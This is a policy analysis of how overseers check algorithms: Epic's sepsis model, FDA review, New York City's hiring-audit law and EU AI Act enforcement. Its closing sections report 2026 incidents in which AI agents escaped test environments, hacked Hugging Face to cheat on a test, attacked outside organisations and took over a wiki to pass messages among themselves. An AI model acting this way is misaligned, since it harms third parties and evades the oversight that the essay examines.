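Hundreds of hospitals had used the model without recognising how poorly it performed. *Augmentation or erosion?* attributes this to clinicians seeing alerts one patient at a time. A nurse who sees three false alarms in a shift can't tell whether the model is right 12% of the time or 40%, and nobody receives an alert for a case the model misses. By contrast, one prescription is enough to reveal a missing drug code. Using a product seems to expose faults that show up in single cases, but somebody has to count results across many cases to find a fault in a rate. The Michigan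 researchers did this with the hospital's records and ordinary statistics, and needed no AI of their own.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained at each hospital on a clinical definition of sepsis, which addressed two of the main criticisms. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems.

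The new version did better than the old one at every site and on every measure. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Epic's own figures for the new version were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time they roughly matched the outside researchers' results. Epic gave the researchers those figures in a Microsoft Teams meeting, so a hospital can't easily look them up.

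Michigan took part in both studies, so its results allow a rough comparison of the two models. In 2021 the old model caught 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of other patients. The new model, with its threshold set to catch 60% of cases, also wrongly flagged 17%. But the newer study, unlike the older one, left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on the score at that stage. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as misses, the new model caught about 42% of cases, though doctors may well have recognised many of these patients without its help.

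False alarms are still common. Depending on the site, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The study was not designed to test whether the model saves lives. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

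The differences between sites matter most for oversight. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Both hospitals had the same product and each had tuned it to its own records, but Michigan would have missed many more patients with Emory's setting. A regulator could approve the product nationally and still not know whether it works in a given hospital.

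By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the original four years after the Michigan study, and no overseer had made them stop.

### Which hospitals check their models

If a predictive model's performance varies from hospital to hospital, each hospital would ideally check it for itself. Nong and colleagues (2025) studied how many do, using a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked them for bias.

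These percentages seem to count only hospitals that checked most or all of their models. Including those that checked just some raises the 2023 figures to about 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias, so fewer than four in ten hospitals check nothing. The hospitals also reported on themselves, and a "check" could be anything from a study like Michigan's to a few hours' work in a spreadsheet.

Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger groups were more likely to check. The 2024 round of the survey shows how large the difference is between hospitals that belong to a multi-hospital system and those that are independent:

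| US hospitals, 2024 | In a system | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Use predictive AI | 86% | 37% |
| Of those, check most or all models for accuracy | 76% | 41% |
| Of those, check most or all models for bias | 62% | 31% |
| Of those, monitor most or all models after introducing them | 62% | 38% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that about 21% of system hospitals and about 22% of independent ones use predictive AI without checking most of it for accuracy. The shares are similar because independent hospitals are much less likely to use predictive AI, although those that do are far worse at checking it. The independent hospitals' share will rise if they adopt AI faster than they learn to test it. HITECH's history suggests that a subsidy that pays only for adoption would have that effect.

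Hospitals that built their own models were also more likely to check them. Nong and colleagues attribute this to expertise, since building a model and evaluating one take similar skills. The University of Minnesota, where Nong works, also says evaluation is more common at better-funded hospitals that develop their own models. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity, in which related knowledge matters more than use of the technology. A rural hospital that switches on the model in its record software has adopted the technology without learning any statistics, and the same would presumably be true of a regulator that bought a chatbot.

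Small hospitals also have too few cases to evaluate a model well, and training can't solve that. If a hospital treats 30 sepsis patients a year and its model catches 18 of them, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The hospital would need several years of data to tell a good model from a mediocre one, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. Wong and colleagues could be much more precise because they had 7,401 cases from four health systems. Somebody has to pool the data, and a public overseer is an obvious candidate.

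### What the Food and Drug Administration reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, which by law include some software. In 2016 Congress removed some clinical software from the legal definition of a device. Broadly, a program falls outside the FDA's authority if it does not analyse medical images or signals, supports a health professional's decision, and lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation. A program that displays the treatment guideline for a patient's diagnosis is exempt, while one that analyses scans for tumours is a device.

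A sepsis alert is harder to classify. It goes to a professional, who makes the decision, but a doctor with minutes to act can hardly review the reasoning behind a score. In 2022 guidance, the FDA took the view that software raising such time-critical alarms is a device. By then, hundreds of hospitals had Epic's first model, which had not gone through FDA review. In April 2024 the agency authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, made by Prenosis. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on decision-support software, partly so that some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation would avoid device requirements.

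Most devices that need review go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's device centre handles about 3,500 of these submissions a year. Manufacturers of some lower-risk devices may instead hire an FDA-accredited organisation to do the first review. This resembles the certification of health records, except that the FDA then makes the final decision.

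Few manufacturers use outside reviewers. GAO's *Medical Devices*, an audit from September 2026, found that outside organisations had done 617 reviews between 2018 and 2025, about 2% of the total. The FDA must audit these reviewers periodically and had done so 25 times, but it had set no time limit for finishing an audit or telling the reviewer the result. Vaintrob hoped that outside auditors could stand in for a government that never catches up. This evidence suggests that they would not take much work off the government soon, and that it would need to get better at overseeing them.

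Newer products raise questions that the FDA has not yet settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and asked for comments on how to assess them before and after they go on sale. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is also among the agency's priorities for device guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. Monitoring after sale would matter a great deal for a product like Epic's, because its accuracy depends on the hospital and a review before sale relies mostly on data from the developer.

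### The FDA's staff and its own AI

The FDA has had to do this with fewer people. Layoffs in 2025 were expected to affect around 3,500 of its workers, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers*. When the agency had some 2,200 open positions, PharmaVoice reported that many managers with decades of experience had taken early retirement. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, put the number of open positions at more than 1,000 in November. The fall could mean that recruitment is working, though an agency can also reduce its vacancies by cancelling them. Officials in the device centre say they are concentrating on restaffing, and the headline of RAPS's *Tarver* describes the centre as being on a "recruiting tear".

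The FDA's leadership has also been unstable. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in 2026, and the nominee to replace him was still waiting for Senate confirmation in November. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported on 1 December that some analysts now expected no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term.

Yet the FDA has adopted AI quickly. In June 2025 it gave staff across the agency Elsa, a language model that summarises documents and helps to write reports. In December it announced plans for AI agents to support reviews, inspections and administrative work. According to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, the agency reported 148% more AI uses in 2025 than in 2024. Makary, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have all left, which creates some doubt about who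 is in charge of this work, although the agency has appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI (RAPS, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*). The FDA (2026) now describes its tools on a web page about "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

There is little evidence that Elsa has improved the FDA's work. When the agency announced its AI plans in May 2025, it quoted a reviewer who said tasks that had taken three days could now be done in minutes. Two months later, CNN reported that employees had seen Elsa invent studies. Both accounts are anecdotal, and the FDA does not appear to have published a comparison of reviews done with and without the tool. It could have obtained one quite easily by giving Elsa to half of its reviewers first and comparing their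 speed and error rates with those of the rest. It would be hard to work out Elsa's effect afterwards from average review times, because thousands of staff left while it was being introduced.

Even a very good version of Elsa would have limited value for checking a product like the sepsis model. It could help a reviewer find a weak definition of sepsis in a developer's 600-page submission, which would have been useful in 2018. But no summary of a submission can show how the model performs in a hospital where the developer never tested it. To assess that, the FDA would need data on patients' outcomes, which hospitals have.

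### Transparency rules for prediction tools

A separate federal rule is meant to help hospitals check models themselves. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to give users information for evaluating the AI tools they supply (also described in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*). For predictive models, this information covers 31 items, including the model's purpose, its training data, how the developer tested it for accuracy and fairness, and how often it is updated. People often call this a "model card" or compare it to a food label.

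A hospital that had read such a card for Epic's first model could have seen that the model defined sepsis by a billing code and used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor could find that worrying without much statistical training. But the rule only requires disclosure and sets no minimum accuracy. For some items, including results from tests on outside data, a developer may state that it has no information. The card also describes the developer's patients, so the hospital still has to find out about its own.

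In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the model-card requirements as part of a plan to cut more than half of its certification criteria. It argued that the criteria burden developers. A large teaching hospital would lose relatively little if the model-card requirements were removed, since it can run its own tests and has enough business to offer that a developer will answer its questions. An independent rural hospital would lose more because it lacks both the testing capacity and the buying power.

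The certifiers who passed eClinicalWorks lacked a strong incentive to find faults, and they had no evidence of how the product behaved outside a test that the developer could predict. For the sepsis model, overseers chiefly lacked evidence from hospitals' own patients, and many smaller hospitals also lacked the skill to produce it. Overseers' slow adoption of technology explains little of this. A certifier could have caught the missing drug codes by testing one drug beyond the expected sixteen, and the FDA, which has adopted AI faster than many public bodies, still depends on hospitals to count the cases that a model misses.

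## New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who screen applicants with certain software to have an outside auditor test it for bias every year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law is a fair test of Vaintrob's idea that outside auditors could stand in for a government without technical capacity, because the agency that enforces it admits it has no expertise in AI.

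### What employers have to do

The city council passed the law in late 2021 and put the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which also pursues hidden fees and unpaid wages, in charge of enforcing it. The law covers software that uses statistics, machine learning or AI to score, rank or classify candidates, if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists DCWP's three ways to meet that test: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. The law doesn't cover software that looks for potential candidates before they apply.

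An employer using a tool covered by the law needs an audit less than a year old from a private auditor independent of the government and the employer. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor may not work for the employer or the tool's developer, or have a direct financial interest in either, but does not need the city's approval. The employer or developer still hires the auditor, an arrangement researchers have tested in experiments with pollution audits.

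The employer must publish a summary of the results, including the source of the data and the number of people whose race or sex the auditor did not know. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, though a general notice on its website is enough. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, according to ADP TotalSource (2026), and they can accumulate daily. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not say whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement.

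### The impact ratio

The main number in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. US enforcement agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

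The audit required by Local Law 144 is closer to a measurement than to a check against a standard, because the law sets no pass mark. The law allows an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 to publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Many tools score each applicant and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above it, the ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview, but the published ratio is still 1.

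### What researchers found

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The sample included employers already identified in an earlier search for audits, so the share of employers in general with audit reports was probably lower.

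Wright and colleagues found no audit for 253 of the 267 employers in the sample with jobs open in the city. An employer that posts nothing may have no hiring algorithm, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. They call this "null compliance". In principle, anywhere from none to all of the 253 could be breaking the law. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

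Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, auditors told the researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding an audit made financial sense for those clients because the penalty for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while publishing a bad ratio could help rejected applicants bring a much larger discrimination case.

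Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. This took hundreds of hours, because employers do not have to send their audits to the city and DCWP keeps no public collection. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study. Each distinct report in that study contained about 30 ratios, so low ratios could be rare and still appear in many reports.

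Gerchick and colleagues were more worried about the data behind the ratios. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and the city does not let auditors estimate it. To see how much the missing data could change the ratios, the researchers assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.8. The tool might also assess 25 people of unknown sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40/125 and the ratio 0.64. If it selected them all, the rate would be 65/125 and the ratio 1.04.

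On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. On the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, 28% could have been below 0.8.

Auditors may use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and the city sets no requirements for that data. About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and in at least one case the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores are the same on average for every group, even if the real tool's scores are not.

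Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, even if they hire for different jobs. For example, a tool might select 30% of women and 50% of men for one job, and the reverse for another, with 100 applicants of each sex for each job. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.6 for each job, but 1 when the data are pooled. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported on a Stanford study that found tools that passed bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

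### The state comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a report calling DCWP's first two years of enforcement ineffective. The fullest summary is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting. The firm sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but law firms' summaries agree on the main findings.

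DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Nobody has ruled on whether these were breaches, and one company may account for several of them.

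The comptroller's staff also called 311, the city's information and complaints line, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. 311 misrouted 75% of the calls, so they never reached DCWP, and told one caller to complain to the employer. DCWP relied on complaints to decide where to look, but according to Timko and Schmidt, it received very few real ones over the same two years.

### Skill, procedure or the law itself

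In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that DCWP had no special expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. This seems to support the argument that regulators who are slow to adopt technology cannot oversee organizations that adopt it quickly.

But the comptroller's staff were also public officials, and they did much better with the same companies. They attributed DCWP's poor results largely to procedure. DCWP had a workbook for investigating possible violations but did not use it. It had also arranged to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had advised on DCWP's rules, but it did not consult that office when assessing possible violations.

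A clerk with a checklist could find some of the faults in these audits. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date on which the employer began using the tool in 86% of audits, though the law requires employers to publish it. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor follows the city's definition and divides by the highest group's rate.

Other faults take more skill to spot. A reviewer has to recognise that random test scores are worthless, and staff who know little about statistics may not realise that they should ask an expert. The comptroller's staff were also professional auditors, so they had auditing skills, though not necessarily any in AI. DCWP could test the two explanations fairly easily by giving its original reviewers the workbook and asking them to check the 32 companies again. If they found most of the 17 problems, procedure would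 be the main cause.

DCWP took its 32 companies from publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. It was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply, and better reviewing would not have helped with those that posted nothing.

The law's narrow definition makes its other requirements hard to apply. Suppose two employers buy the same tool. One weights the tool's score at 40%, the interview at 35% and references at 25%, so the law applies because the score counts more than any other factor. The other weights the score at 40%, the interview at 45% and references at 15%, so the law does not apply. The difference is only in the employers' internal procedures, which neither an applicant nor a computer scientist with a copy of the tool could see.

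Complaints cannot fill that gap. DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but rejected applicants whose employer gave no notice have no way of knowing that a tool was used, even though they have the best grounds for complaint.

DCWP would have learned more by writing to the city's 500 largest employers to ask which hiring tools they use, and how much weight they give each one, than it did in two years of waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that it may do so and rarely does. The comptroller's reading seems more likely to be right, because WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, and DCWP has since agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of tools.

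### The agency's reply and enforcement in 2026

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources meant it had to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office and check that employers renew their audits every year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the comptroller had identified.

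The lack of resources is a reasonable defence, but the first part of the reply is weak. Receiving few complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most callers cannot get through and most applicants do not know what to complain about.

In 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as DCWP commissioner and gave the agency more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. According to The Chief's October report, *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale now advises companies in the city to list their automated hiring tools.

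DCWP's more aggressive enforcement has so far focused on other laws. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes the agency's early cases under Levine. They include cases about delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged illegal fees, but none about Local Law 144. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described enforcement of the hiring law as quiet. Employers that use hiring tools don't send DCWP any information, but one of the delivery cases suggests what the agency could do. It settled with several delivery apps for more than $5 million, and the apps must now report to it monthly to help it catch new violations.

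The law has had some effect even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers had stopped using the tools, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants are better off depends on how biased the human recruiters are, and no law requires audits of recruiters.

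Other states have not copied the annual audit. In Illinois, using AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions has been a civil rights violation since January 2026. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027 and let courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. That could encourage employers to test their tools and disclose the results, whereas New York City's law discourages disclosure.

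DCWP's main problem was a lack of access to evidence, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and do not have to report to the city. Employers also had little incentive to publish bad results. DCWP was short of skill too, but it did not consult the technology office available to it. Its slow adoption of technology explains very little, since the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations by reading documents, checking websites and following a procedure.

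## The European Union's AI Act and the staff who enforce it

New York's hiring law let the city impose only small fines and gave it little idea of which employers used which tools. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives overseers much stronger powers. They can demand documents, data and access to the AI, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. But they may not have enough staff to use these powers.

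### Who oversees whom

The Act separates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, from AI systems built for a particular use. The European Commission, the EU's executive, oversees the developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, a type of body that also checks whether toys and machines on sale are safe, oversee most AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. Marcelin (2026) calls this a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament.

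The strictest rules for AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery. The most capable general-purpose models may pose "systemic risks", for example to public security, so their developers have extra duties to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

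Suppose an Italian bank scores loan applicants with a software company's tool, which runs on a large AI company's model. The AI Office oversees the AI company, and an Italian authority oversees the software company and the bank. If an update to the model made the tool refuse more people from one district, the Italian authority could see the refusals and the AI Office could examine the update. The two offices would have to share what they knew, as the two US regulators did after the flash crash.

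In August 2026 the AI Office also began enforcing the rules on banned practices and transparency for systems built by the same developer as their underlying model, and for systems inside very large online platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### From a document request to a recall

| | AI Office, over general-purpose models | National authorities, over high-risk systems |
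|---|---|---|
| Evidence on paper | Documents and information | Documents, data sets and logs |
| Access to the AI | Can test the model or appoint experts to do so | Can test the system, and see source code as a last resort |
| Strongest order | Withdraw or recall the model | Withdraw or recall the system |
| Maximum fine for most breaches | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |
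| Powers usable from | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 for most high-risk rules |

The AI Office normally begins by asking for information. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores the first request gets another, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. The Commission can also fine a developer for a false, incomplete or misleading answer, even if the developer has broken no other rule (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

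If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or have independent experts do so, with access to the source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI. By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

The Commission can then order the developer to comply, to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before doing so, it usually holds a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The maximum fine is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

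Some models are outside these powers for now, because those on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, advises developers to check which of their models this transitional period covers.

National authorities will have similar powers over high-risk systems. They can also monitor systems remotely and propose joint investigations with the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. But they may demand source code only when documents, data and tests have proved insufficient. This protects trade secrets, but it also means an authority must be good at the earlier checks to show that they were not enough.

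### The logs that high-risk systems must keep

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. A loan tool's log might show the time, model version and score for each application it scored. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can ask to see them.

This is an advance on the Horizon cases, in which subpostmasters had to fight for years to see Fujitsu's error log. The law requires the record to be created in advance and gives an overseer a right to it. But if an applicant complains eight months after a refusal, the bank may have lawfully deleted the log. The Act also sets few requirements for what a log must contain, except for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits.

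Someone also has to be able to read the logs. If a bank handles 2,000 applications a day and the tool records 20 events for each, six months of logs contain about 7.2 million events. That is too many for an ordinary spreadsheet, but a competent analyst with a database could search them without AI.

### How many people enforce the Act

The AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 people when the Office's powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reports that by late September the New York Times put the Office's AI safety unit at about 40 people and found that tight staffing and budgets had hampered enforcement.

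Forty people may be enough for routine work, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If half of the 40 tested models in teams of four, and each test took six weeks, the five teams could finish about 40 tests a year, enough for four models from each of ten developers. But an investigation into a serious incident could easily occupy one or two of those teams for months, and there have been several incidents in 2026.

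The AI Office can also draw on outside experts. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and a panel of independent scientists advises both the AI Office and national authorities. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. Outside experts can help with hard technical questions, but the AI Office still needs enough staff of its own to decide which questions to ask.

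National authorities are harder to assess. Governments had to appoint them and name a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. Marcelin found that the European Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries in March 2026. Three of the eight names on the Commission's page carry a note that the national decision is not yet final.

The Commission's list makes governments look less prepared than they are. Cullen International (2026), a research firm, surveyed 19 countries in April and found national AI laws only in Denmark, Finland and Italy, but Denmark and Finland have no entry on the list. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) gives a better count, covering the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. By September these 30 countries had 41 market surveillance authorities, and only Bulgaria and Iceland had not settled on a structure.

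A government can appoint an authority simply by adding a duty to an existing one. Two-thirds of the mapped countries have divided the work among bodies such as data protection agencies and financial supervisors, and nine of the countries in Cullen International's survey have given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulator. A financial supervisor already understands lending, which helps it greatly in judging a credit model. But if a government hires 12 AI specialists and divides them equally among six authorities, each authority gets two and loses half its specialists if one resigns. The remaining specialist may also struggle to explain ideas to colleagues, as Cohen and Levinthal would predict.

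The most useful figures would be these authorities' staff numbers and budgets. The Act as adopted requires governments to give them enough money and qualified people, and to report on both to the Commission every two years, but no EU-wide totals appear to be public. Publishing the governments' reports would be an easy way to find out which authorities have been set up but have few staff and little money.

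### The first four months of enforcement

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

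That criticism may be a little unfair. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office. It is unclear whether the report arrived before the blog post. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but sets no deadline in hours or days for these models. In July the AI Office also had no power to fine anyone for reporting late.

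The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining that power. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Some of the largest developers may have received no request at this stage, because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

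Another incident shows how much the AI Office depends on what companies choose to report. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report, but he would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published later that month, said OpenAI had not reported the incident. Regnier's statement is probably the better evidence, since the Commission receives the reports.

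The other incident took place in May, when OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online library of software. Independent security researchers revealed it in September, and the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no official report. OpenAI said its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI may have been within its rights not to report the incident, since the Act does not make clear how bad an incident must be to count as serious. But an overseer needs to hear about borderline cases to decide which ones should count.

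In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

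Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations may follow in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already said that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast-changing technology. Yet the AI Office was preparing its first cases only about four months after gaining its powers, which is quick compared with the 12 years the SEC's audit trail took to complete.

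### Whether the Act covers a developer's own tests

The Act may not apply to these incidents, however many staff enforce it. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, argues that the Hugging Face attack falls under this exclusion because the affected model was unreleased and the test was internal.

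People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the attacks could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives that view some support, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The duty to consider risks from development would mean very little if everything that happened during development were exempt.

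However, Article 55 applies to developers of models that are already on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic have such models, so the Commission can argue that the duty applies to them as companies. A start-up that had released nothing could perhaps let an agent escape without breaking the Act. Herbosch concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The courts may have to decide, and until they do, companies' lawyers have good grounds to give the AI Office less than it asks for.

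### Checking what developers report

In November, The Future Society and other groups argued in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, Uuk reports. They called on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, how much computing power a developer used or how a model scored in tests. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

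Verification makes fines a stronger deterrent. If a company can lose at most €300 million by giving a misleading answer, and the AI Office has a 1% chance of noticing, the expected penalty is €3 million. With a 20% chance, it is €60 million. Doubling the chance of detection deters a company about as much as doubling the fine, and the AI Office can raise that chance without a new law.

Some of the improvement can come from outsiders. The AI Office has opened separate channels for whistleblowers, complaints from the public, and companies that build products on other developers' models. These channels cost little and could be very productive, given that outside researchers exposed the RubyGems incident and a software technician exposed eClinicalWorks. They work less well when only the developer's own staff could see a fault and none of them reports it.

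Legal power is still useful before the staff arrive, because it obliges companies to answer and creates a written record that a later investigation can test. But Engin and colleagues warned that without the means to test that record, the AI Office may be unable to tell whether a company has complied.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The rules for most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the first set by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

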